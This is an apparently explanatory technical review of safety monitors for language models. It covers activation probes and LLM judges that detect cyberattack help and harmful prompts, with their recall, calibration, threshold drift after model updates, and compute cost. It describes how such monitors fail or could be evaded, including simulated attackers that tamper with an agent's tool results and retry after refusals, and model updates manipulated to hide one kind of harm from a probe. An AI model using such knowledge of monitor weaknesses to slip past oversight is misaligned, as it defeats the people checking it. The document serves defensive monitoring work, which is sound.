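Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe has the most detailed results at low false-alarm rates, and its rivals are current models. It monitors sessions in which the company's model Beam works as an agent, and looks for help with cyberattacks. The probe works through a session one token at a time:

1. It takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's layers.
2. A small neural network layer reduces them to 64 features.
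3. The probe uses these features to update a memory of 128 numbers.
4. A weighted sum of the memory, passed through a sigmoid, gives the token's score.

Step 3 makes the probe recurrent. The update is

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) · mₜ₋₁ + gₜ · cₜ,

where cₜ is new content computed from the current token and gₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each old number to replace. The memory lets a request early in a session affect the score of a command thousands of tokens later. The probe has 349,697 parameters, about 328,000 of them in step 2.

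Alfano and colleagues trained it on sessions with a median length of 18,600 tokens. About 28,000 sessions came from real deployment, 17,000 from simulated attacks and 7,000 from outside vendors. In the simulated attacks, a language model played the attacker and could send messages, alter the results of Beam's tools, and go back to an earlier point when Beam refused. The training loss, applied within each labelled chunk, is a variant of the one Cunningham, Wei and colleagues designed to penalize confident false alarms.

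The test used 6,282 other sessions, with 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. The judges, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each received a policy with 42 detailed questions and gave every chunk a harm score from 0 to 100. The researchers set each classifier's thresholds on separate validation sessions, so that at most 1% or 5% of the harmless sessions contained a flagged chunk. The table shows recall on the test sessions. The "network without memory" scores each token separately.

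| Classifier | Harmful chunks, 1% setting | Harmful chunks, 5% setting | Harmful sessions, 1% setting | Harmful sessions, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 65.0% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Network without memory | 50.3% | 83.3% | 75.7% | 92.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 64.9% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36.8% | 60.6% | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.9% | 52.0% | 40.1% | 85.8% |

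The probe's 93.1% and Kimi K3's 72.7% are recall by chunk, which measures how well each classifier finds the harmful parts of a session. At the same 5% setting, the probe found 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 found 92.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the two are nearly equal for an operator who only wants to know which sessions to review. At the stricter setting, the probe leads more clearly, by 7 points over GLM and 15 over Kimi K3.

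At the 5% setting, the probe also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 (10.8% against 7.2%), so some of its lead in recall came from flagging more chunks overall. But it had the best pAUROC₁₀ by chunk, 0.884 against 0.781 for Kimi K3. Its lead over GLM at the 1% setting is also convincing, because the two flagged almost the same share of harmless chunks (1.59% for the probe and 1.57% for GLM), while the probe found 65.0% of harmful chunks and GLM found 36.8%.

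The probe flagged more than 5% of harmless chunks because the 5% target applied only to harmless sessions. It flagged 0.8% of chunks in those sessions, but 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions. When Alfano and colleagues read these flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful, so the probe may be somewhat better than its scores indicate.

For blocking, the timing of the first alert matters as much as the total number of sessions caught. At the 5% setting, the first alert came after the first harmful chunk in 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, and another 168 had no alert at all. So in about a third of harmful sessions, at least one harmful request or action passed without an alert. The probe also did worse on real traffic than on simulated attacks. At the 1% setting, it caught 72.7% of harmful sessions from deployment, compared with 92.1% of those from simulations.

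Memory seems to help the probe find harmful chunks, since the network without memory did much worse when scored by chunk but only slightly worse when scored by session. Three other designs with different kinds of memory did nearly as well as the Iris design.

Alfano and colleagues trained matched versions of the recurrent probe with either one label per chunk or one label per session. Chunk labels worked far better for locating harmful requests, with a pAUROC₁₀ of about 0.90 against 0.60 to 0.65. Session labels worked slightly better for identifying harmful sessions, by about 0.01 to 0.02. A team that only wants to select sessions for review could therefore label each session once, which would take about 52,000 labels instead of a million.

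### Isolated cyberattack requests

The ranking changed on CyberSecEval, a public test of single requests. Alfano and colleagues used 1,000 requests for help with known attack techniques and 750 harmless security questions, and kept the thresholds from the validation sessions.

| Classifier | AUROC | pAUROC₁₀ | Recall, 1% setting | Harmless requests flagged, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% |
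| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% |

The probe has the highest AUROC of the four and the lowest pAUROC₁₀. Its pAUROC₁₀ deficit against Kimi K3 is within the margin of error, but its deficit against DeepSeek is larger. Going by the last two columns, if a million requests resembled these harmless questions and 100 more were attacks, the probe would catch 68 attacks with 20,000 false alarms, while GLM would catch 62 with about 2,700. GLM's false-alarm figure is very rough because it flagged only two of the 750 harmless questions, and most real requests are much easier to recognise as harmless. Still, few operators would accept so many extra false alarms to catch six more attacks.

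### Labels from a slower judge

The same model judge labelled the training chunks and the 6,282 test sessions, making many calls for each chunk. Training a probe on its labels in effect compresses this slow judge into a fast classifier. The rival judges made only one call per chunk, with low reasoning effort. Alfano and colleagues point out that a probe can therefore beat a single-call judge without being better than the process that produced its labels.

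This makes the result useful, because the slow judge would be too expensive to run on every chunk of live traffic. But it is weak evidence on whether activations contain information that a judge can't get from the text, since a judge that made as many calls as the labelling process might match or beat the probe. In CyberSecEval, the test's design determines which requests are harmful, and the probe lost its lead there at low false-alarm rates. This may be because having learned patterns in the labelling judge's decisions no longer helped it, or because single requests differ so much from the long sessions it was trained on, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

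The results also don't show whether a linear probe with few labels beats a judge. The Iris probe is nonlinear, and Alfano and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a plain linear probe. They also chose among 648 combinations of design and settings using a validation set of 117,671 labelled chunks, several times more than most probe studies use for training. A model wrote all the labels, so a team with a clear policy and a large computing budget could copy the method without many human labellers, though it would still need some human labels to check the judge.

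### Probes and guard models on public moderation sets

Probes often beat guard models on public moderation sets, but usually after training on data from the same collection as the test. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on averaged activations from Gemma-3-27B. They used WildGuardMix, a large collection of labelled prompts, many of them adversarial. They trained on about 69,000 prompts, chose settings using 17,000 more, and tested on 1,725.

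| Classifier | Trained on WildGuardMix | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 86.86 |
| Probe with products of activations | Yes | 88.50 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | No | 86.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | No | 83.24 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 76.85 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | No | 69.90 |

The linear probe, with 5,377 parameters, beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 by 10 points. However, the researchers caution that they did little to optimise the judges' prompt and that nobody had fine-tuned the outside models for this kind of data. Even so, an old, small judge with a basic prompt and no labels matched the probe, which had tens of thousands of labels. The 0.23-point gap between them is too small to be meaningful on 1,725 prompts.

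Oldfield and colleagues also took a linear probe trained on WildGuardMix and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts labelled to a different standard. Its F1 fell to 46.27. It caught 79% of toxic prompts but also flagged 12.5% of harmless ones (the FPR). Only about 7% of the prompts are toxic, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, the same recall and FPR would have given an F1 of 82. Much of the drop therefore comes from how rare toxic prompts are in ToxicChat, but an FPR of 12.5% would still be far too high for most uses.

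WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, allows a better-matched comparison because it shares its training data, WildGuardMix, with the probes in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026). These probes use activations from Llama-3.2-3B. They first combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combine the layers. The simplest probe takes a maximum or average at both steps and has about 3,000 parameters. The second learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and has about 100,000. The largest has 35 million and uses attention, so that tokens and layers can influence each other's contribution.

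| Classifier trained on WildGuardMix | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Learned weights | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Attention | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 70.8 |

When trained on data from the same source, the plain probe does worse than the guard on both sets, and the gap is much larger on unfamiliar text. The attention probe roughly matches the guard on both. Probes can therefore match a guard model with less compute, but in this study they needed millions of parameters and tens of thousands of labels. Meyoyan and Del Corro took the guards' scores from other papers and describe the comparison on ToxicChat as indicative rather than controlled.

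When the probes were trained on ToxicChat itself, the attention probe's score rose from 72.9 to 84.5 and the plain probe's from 53.3 to 73.5. Comparing these probes with WildGuard would have shown the attention probe ahead by up to 14 points, almost entirely because it was trained on the same kind of data as the test.

Even older guard models sometimes outperform nonlinear probes. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a probe with 12.6 million parameters scored 82.7 on BeaverTails, a set of question-answer pairs. It beat Llama Guard 2 (71.8) but not WildGuard (84.4) or MD-Judge (86.7). Anthropic's tests of jailbreak detection suggest that how well probes compare depends on the size of the other classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier with 2% as many parameters as the monitored model.

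### A guard model with the wrong average

The broadest of these comparisons, in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), covers eight public datasets. It tests HERALD, a probe trained on WildGuardMix. At each layer, HERALD finds a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then measures how strongly the activation at a prompt's last token points that way. A tiny network classifies the prompt from seven features of the resulting sequence of numbers, such as how steadily they rise and at which layer they first become high. The idea is that a disguised request may look increasingly harmful from layer to layer as the model processes its meaning.

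Mohammad and Bayazıt report an average F1 of 89.3 for the best version of HERALD, on the model OLMo2-7B, and 87.8 for the best of four guard models. But the eight scores they list for that guard average 90.3, so the guard has the higher average unless one of the scores is a misprint. HERALD scores higher on five of the eight sets, but 4 points lower on ToxicChat and 8 points lower on a moderation set from OpenAI. On the other three models they tested, HERALD averages between 84.7 and 86.3. They also state that HERALD beats every guard at detecting jailbreaks on all four models, but their table shows this only for OLMo2-7B.

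HERALD's training data came from the same collection as one of the eight test sets, so the other seven are a fairer test than most probes get. The paper identifies the guards only as A, B, C and D, so readers can't tell what data they were trained on, how old they are, or whether those seven sets are as fair a test of them.

HERALD did quite well with few labels. With 100 training samples from WildGuardMix, it reached an F1 of 77 to 84 on three of the models, compared with 86 to 88 with the full training set. The best guard model scored 86.8 on the same benchmark. A team whose policy matches that guard's would therefore do better to use the guard than to train this probe on 100 examples, if it can run a second model.

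The named guard models in these moderation comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. None of the studies reports a result for Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or YuFeng-XGuard, so the probes' leads over Llama Guard may not hold against newer guards.

Operators also can't tell from F1 scores how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use. Mohammad and Bayazıt report false alarms separately, and HERALD flagged less than 1.5% of prompts on average across seven harmless sets. Those sets include mathematics and programming problems, on which it raised almost no false alarms. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, it flagged 2.9% to 6.1%, depending on the model, which would mean 29,000 to 61,000 false alarms per million such requests.

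## Calibration and the transfer of thresholds

HERALD raised almost no false alarms on mathematics problems but flagged up to 6.1% of everyday instructions, so a false-positive rate measured on one kind of text may not hold on another. People often call this a calibration problem, but "calibration" has two meanings. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of texts that score 0.8 are harmful. A threshold is calibrated if it flags the share of harmless texts the operator intended, such as 1%.

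Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a threshold to keep its FPR. Suppose someone halves every logit of a calibrated classifier. A score of 0.98 becomes 0.88, which is no longer an accurate probability, but the texts stay in the same order, so a threshold set at the top 1% of harmless scores still flags exactly the same texts. Now suppose the classifier is calibrated, so that 30% of texts scoring 0.3 are harmful, and the threshold is 0.25. If many security engineers start using the product, more harmless texts will score 0.3 and the FPR will rise, even if every score is still an accurate probability.

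### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how well probabilities match frequencies is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability a classifier gives to its own verdict. A text with a harm score of 0.1 gets the verdict "harmless" with a confidence of 0.9. If bin b holds n_b of the N texts, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − average confidence(b)|.

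The table works this out for 1,000 invented texts.

| Confidence | Texts | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 60 | 0.85 | 70% | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 800 | 0.98 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.080 |

The ECE is 0.099, and most of it comes from the top bin. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents the guard model LLaDA-Guard, also reports an overconfident error rate, the share of all texts that a guard misclassifies with confidence above 90%. Here the rate is 9.6%, or 96 texts.

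A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 10% of texts are harmful, a classifier that gives every text a harm score of 0.1 has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. Small test sets also inflate the ECE, because the observed accuracy in each bin varies by chance. A perfectly calibrated classifier tested on 125 texts, spread evenly over these five bins, would typically show an ECE of about 6%.

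### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Two common corrections leave the classifier alone and adjust its logit z before the sigmoid:

- temperature scaling: p = σ(z / T)
- Platt scaling: p = σ(az + b)

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down, which temperature scaling can't do because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. The high-stakes probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained would have needed this shift, because they mostly underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. Neither method changes the order of the texts as long as T and a are positive, so they can't improve the AUROC.

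Both methods need labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. They fit only one or two numbers, which takes few labels, but they need more when the scores are very confident, because such scores carry little information about b. If a is fixed, the standard error of b is about 1/√(Σ s(1 − s)), where s is the score of each labelled text. For 100 texts scoring near 0.1 or 0.9, this is 0.33, so the right value for a text scored 0.50 could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66. With 1,000 such texts, the range is 0.45 to 0.55.

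### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train probes on data that is half harmful, which makes high scores look much more alarming than they are. Suppose a probe's scores are accurate on such data and it gives a conversation 0.99. The odds of harm are then 99 to 1, but only where half of all conversations are harmful. If the harmful share is π₀ in training and π in deployment, Bayes' rule gives

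deployment odds = s / (1 − s) × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

When π₀ = ½, the last term is 1. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the odds are 99 × 1/9,999 = 0.0099, so the true probability is about 1%.

| Score on balanced data | True probability if 1 in 100 is harmful | True probability if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1.0% |
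| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

The correction subtracts the same amount from every logit, 9.2 in the last column, so it works like the b in Platt scaling. It needs an estimate of π but no labels for individual texts. It doesn't change which texts exceed a threshold set at 1% FPR.

The formula assumes that only the proportions differ, and that harmful and harmless texts otherwise look as they did in training. It also relies on extreme scores that few teams can check. By the 3/n rule, confirming that only one in 10,000 texts scoring 0.9999 in a balanced set is harmless would take about 30,000 labelled texts with no harmless ones among them. Labelling 100 randomly chosen flagged conversations from real traffic takes much less work. If 10 of them are harmful, the true share of harmful conversations among those flagged is probably between 5% and 17%, whatever the probe's scores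 were.

### Ties and wording in a judge's scores

When a judge gives many texts the same whole-number score, no threshold can separate them. Suppose 4 out of 1,000 harmless texts score above 90 and 22 score exactly 90. Flagging only scores above 90 gives an FPR of 0.4%, and also flagging scores of 90 raises it to 2.6%. An operator with an FPR limit of 1% must therefore flag only scores above 90 and miss every attack that scored exactly 90.

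Alfano and colleagues encountered this when they set thresholds to flag at most 1% of 3,846 harmless sessions (38 sessions). The Iris Cyber Probe flagged 38, but Kimi K3 flagged only 23. Ties probably don't explain much of Kimi K3's lower recall, though, because at the same thresholds Kimi K3 flagged more of the harmless test sessions than the probe did (1.22% versus 0.98%).

Operators can break ties at random. In the invented example, randomly flagging 6 of every 22 texts that score 90 gives an FPR of 1% on average, although it treats texts with the same score differently. Operators can also average the scores from several calls, or use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers instead of the number it outputs.

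Answer probabilities are less useful if the model reasons first, probably because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model for text and images were at zero or one after the model wrote out its reasoning. At an FPR of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that gave only the label had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

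Changing the prompt can also shift a judge's scores. McKenzie and colleagues used four templates, including one that had the model answer "high" or "low" and another that had it answer A or B. If the model is generally more likely to give one of the two answers, every text's score shifts. A threshold therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was set for, and an operator who edits the policy should set it again.

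### Guard models are often confidently wrong

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, which their accuracy didn't justify.

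The averages combine datasets with very different results. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on HarmBench's requests, while WildGuard had 33.8% and 6.3% on the same two sets. Differences in policy probably explain some of this. A guard that confidently applies different rules from a dataset's will appear overconfident when measured by ECE, and rescaling its scores can't remove the difference in rules.

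On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The other 21 or more points must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. An operator who raised WildGuard's threshold to reduce false alarms could therefore miss many attacks that it catches at a threshold of 0.5.

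Liu and colleagues tried three corrections. The table gives the average ECE in per cent for some of the guards.

| Guard model | Text | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
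| HarmBench-Mistral | Replies | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | Replies | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Contextual calibration needs no labels. It gives the guard a text with no content, such as a single space, and uses the result to cancel out any general bias toward one verdict. Given only a space, Llama Guard 2 gave "safe" a probability of 98.9%, and one version of Aegis-Guard gave it 29.4%. The method slightly improved five of the six guards on prompts but made most of them worse on replies.

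Batch calibration estimates the same preference from the average score on a batch of unlabelled texts. It made all six guards worse on prompts. If nearly every text in the batch is harmful, the method treats the high average as a bias and changes scores that were right.

Temperature scaling helped most consistently on replies, where it improved eight of the nine guards, but never by more than 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest's 450 prompts and applied it to every dataset. For Llama Guard, this cut the ECE on XSTest itself from 20.5% to 9.4%. The ECE fell only from 68.1% to 66.7% on HarmBench's requests, and it rose from 9.0% to 12.0% on OpenAI's moderation set. Fitting a temperature on a few hundred labeled prompts from one dataset can therefore leave a guard poorly calibrated on others.

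Newer guards are still miscalibrated. According to *Safety Reconstructed*, LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE of the guards compared, at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard classifies very well, but its confidence is less reliable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also reports that Llama Guard 3's scores varied between paraphrases of the same reply, and that the scores of smaller guards varied even more.

### Probe thresholds after a model update

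A further problem with probes is that their scores can change on the same text if the company replaces the monitored model with a newer version but keeps the old probe and threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how this affects the false-positive rate.

For each update, they trained linear probes on the old model's activations for 3,200 prompts, averaged over tokens. They set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts. Then they ran test prompts through the new model and applied the old probe and threshold to its activations. They made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters.

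The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. For five of the comparisons, the table shows the change in FPR averaged over many random splits of the harmless prompts.

| Update | FPR multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
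| Llama-3-8B, base to Instruct | 2.4 | 42.0%, 54.1% | 0.916, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training stage | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so the probe would flag about 150,000 of every million harmless prompts instead of 10,000. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the probe missed far more harmful prompts without a large rise in false alarms that could alert someone to the problem.

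A small shift in the scores is enough to cause this. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the 1% threshold is 2.33. If the update raises every score by 1.3, the FPR becomes 15%. The ranking and the AUROC don't change, because harmful scores rise by the same amount. Updates can also stretch the distribution. Shire and Kim examined several layers of each model in the nine comparisons that used newer updates, for a total of 63 cases. Changes in the mean and spread together predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of these cases, compared with 73.0% for the change in the mean alone.

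This suggests a simple check. The team keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold T, runs them through the new model, and calculates

G = Φ̄((T − μ₁) / σ₁) ÷ Φ̄((T − μ₀) / σ₀).

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the new ones, and Φ̄(x) is the share of a normal distribution above x. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The table compares this check with three alternatives on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. "Damaged" means that the FPR had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

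| Check | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05, or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated FPR ratio G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the stored prompts that score above the threshold works about as well as the formula and is probably the better choice for most teams. The AUROC check misses nearly all the damage because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

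The figure of 10 in 18 probably overstates how often an ordinary update at least doubles the FPR. Eight of the ten cases were in the first nine comparisons, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one and the new model got raw prompts without its usual chat format. The other nine comparisons used later releases and training stages, and the FPR at least doubled in two of them. Both of those updates also changed the text around the prompt. Of the six updates that kept the format the same, five kept the FPR within a factor of two, and the sixth lowered it by more than that (last row of the table of updates).

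*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) suggests that updates can also damage the ranking. Duan tested frozen probes on two models after 12 kinds of update. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, while storing the model's weights less precisely did so in at most 3.3%. Across all the updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of 10 points of recall at 1% FPR. Duan's probes read only the last token and were trained on at most 700 examples, but it isn't clear whether that explains why they degraded more than Shire and Kim's. After fine-tuning, a team should check the ranking and the threshold separately.

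### One threshold on different kinds of sessions

A threshold may give a very different false positive rate (FPR) in a new setting, even if the model doesn't change. Alfano and colleagues ran the Iris Cyber Probe, with its thresholds from the challenging validation sessions, on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real people's work with coding agents.

| Classifier | SWE-chat sessions flagged, 1% setting | SWE-chat sessions flagged, 5% setting |
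|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 18 sessions and Kimi K3 flagged one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe scored every token while the judges read whole sessions and had separate thresholds. But all four flagged far fewer than 5% of sessions, so the validation sessions poorly predicted the FPR on ordinary coding work for the judges as well as the probe.

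The error can also go the other way. At the same 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from simulated attacks, 6.9% of those from deployment, and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points. An operator whose users mostly write ordinary code could lower the threshold, catch more attacks and still flag few harmless sessions. The operator would need harmless sessions from those users to find out how far to lower it.

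An operator must also set the threshold on the unit that will trigger an alarm, such as a single step or a whole task. If a monitor checks each step of an agent's task and has an FPR of 1% per step, a harmless task of 20 steps has about an 18% chance of a false alarm if errors on different steps are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore measures false alarms per task. On one benchmark for web agents, this left only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting the threshold. By the 3/n rule, even a monitor that flagged none of the 23 could have an FPR of about 13%. This is above the paper's 10% target, so the paper does not set a threshold for that target, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

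### What recalibration costs in labels

After a model update, a team that has kept its harmless prompts can reset a threshold for prompts without new labels. The prompts are still harmless, so the team only has to run them through the new model and find the score that 1% of them exceed. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts, the average FPR in the nine older comparisons returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. A single reset is less exact. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is at about the tenth-highest score, and the true FPR could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range is about 0.7% to 1.3%.

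Duan found that realigning the new model's activations with the old ones restores the AUROC, but realignment does not reliably return the FPR to its target. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of it left the FPR more than a factor of 1.5 from the target every time, and another did so in about half of the cases.

The stored prompts must not include harmful ones. When Shire and Kim replaced just ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that the probe scored very highly, the reset threshold rose above nearly every score, and recall fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Using unlabelled traffic carries a similar risk. A random sample of 1,000 conversations will usually contain no harmful ones if the rate of harm is one in 10,000, but about ten if it is one in 100.

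Resetting the threshold restores the FPR but not necessarily the recall. After the largest Mistral update, recall at 1% FPR was 35.1%, down from 39.6% with the old model. Measuring recall requires labelled harmful prompts. Shire and Kim used 47 to 99 in each of three categories for a separate check, which caught updates manipulated to hide one kind of harm from the probe. Those labels remain valid after an update, as long as the team keeps them out of training and away from attackers.

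Replies take more work, because the new model writes different ones. Labels on the old model's replies are still correct, but those replies may no longer resemble what the probe will score. To reset the threshold, the team has to collect new replies and label at least the harmless ones. Measuring recall or refitting Platt scaling also requires labeled harmful replies.

A text-only judge doesn't need a new threshold for prompts when the monitored model changes. If the judge and its instruction stay the same, a prompt gets the same score whichever model answers it, apart from any randomness in the judge's output. For replies, the judge's calibration can vary with the model that wrote them. Liu and colleagues tested guard models on replies to jailbreaks from ten models. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on Llama 2's replies and 49.4% on Solar's, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. These figures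 describe probabilities rather than thresholds, and the groups of replies were small, but an operator has good reason to recheck a judge's threshold for replies when the monitored model changes.

The judge's supplier may also update it, which can shift its scores just as an update to the monitored model shifts a probe's. An operator who runs a judge with downloadable weights can keep the same version for years, but has to recalibrate a probe whenever the monitored model is updated.

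## Cost, and calling a judge only when the probe is unsure

Resetting a probe after every model update takes work, but usually far less compute than running a judge on every conversation. McKenzie and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations a probe and a judge each need per token. Their estimates give the following totals for a 1,000-token conversation with Llama-3.3-70B.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Operations for 1,000 tokens | Compared with the 70B model's own work |
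|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 2 × 8,192 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 0.00001% |
| 8B judge | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 11% |
| 70B judge | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 100% |

The judges' figures use a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For the probe, the paper counts each such pair as one operation. Counting the probe's operations the same way as the judges' would double its total, but the 8B judge would still use about 500,000 times as many.

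A probe that reads every layer also takes very little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that one on Gemma-3-27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4B model. They assumed 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, but McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376 for the same model. With the larger dimensions, the probe needs 667,000 operations, which is still 12,000 times fewer than the 4B model.

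The table understates the judge's cost in three ways. First, it leaves out the judge's instruction. For a 1,000-token conversation, a 2,000-token policy would triple the text the judge has to process, unless the server can reuse its work on the policy. Second, the table leaves out the part of a language model's work that grows with the square of the text's length. This adds about 1% to the 70B judge's cost at 1,000 tokens but nearly doubles it at 100,000. Third, the table assumes that the judge reads the conversation only once. A judge that checks each of 20 equal chunks along with everything before it reads 10.5 times the length of the conversation. If it can reuse 85% of this input, as Alfano and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates, it still has to process about 1.6 times the length.

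### When activations are not free

A probe adds little computation only because the monitored model has already computed the activations. A customer of a closed model can't read its activations, so they would have to run an open model alongside it and probe that instead. With Llama-3.3-70B and a probe on layer 31 of 80, the customer could stop the model at that layer but would still need about 39% of its full computation. This is 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per 1,000 tokens, more than three times as many as the 8B judge uses. A company that wants to use a probe fitted to one model on conversations with another would likewise have to run the first model on those conversations.

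Even a company that runs its own model may find the activations hard to reach. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM batches tokens from many users' requests and changes the batch at every step, so the probe software must work out each time which activation belongs to which user. For Llama-type models, vLLM also delays one addition until the next layer, so a simple program that copies a layer's first output would give the probe the wrong numbers without an error message. Khatri's software corrects for this, but it works only with one of vLLM's speed optimisations turned off and copies the activations from the graphics processor (GPU) to ordinary memory before scoring them.

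Khatri measured the overhead only for the small model GPT-2 on a laptop. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to each generated token, or 2.7% of the time the token took. A GPU generates tokens much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of the total. When a probe took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model needed for a token, the software had to either skip half of the activations or generate tokens at half speed.

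### Measured overhead on a large model

Alfano and colleagues measured the overhead of the Iris Cyber Probe on Beam, the model it was built for, which they ran on four GPUs. The server held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth GPU to itself, output fell by 0.6%.

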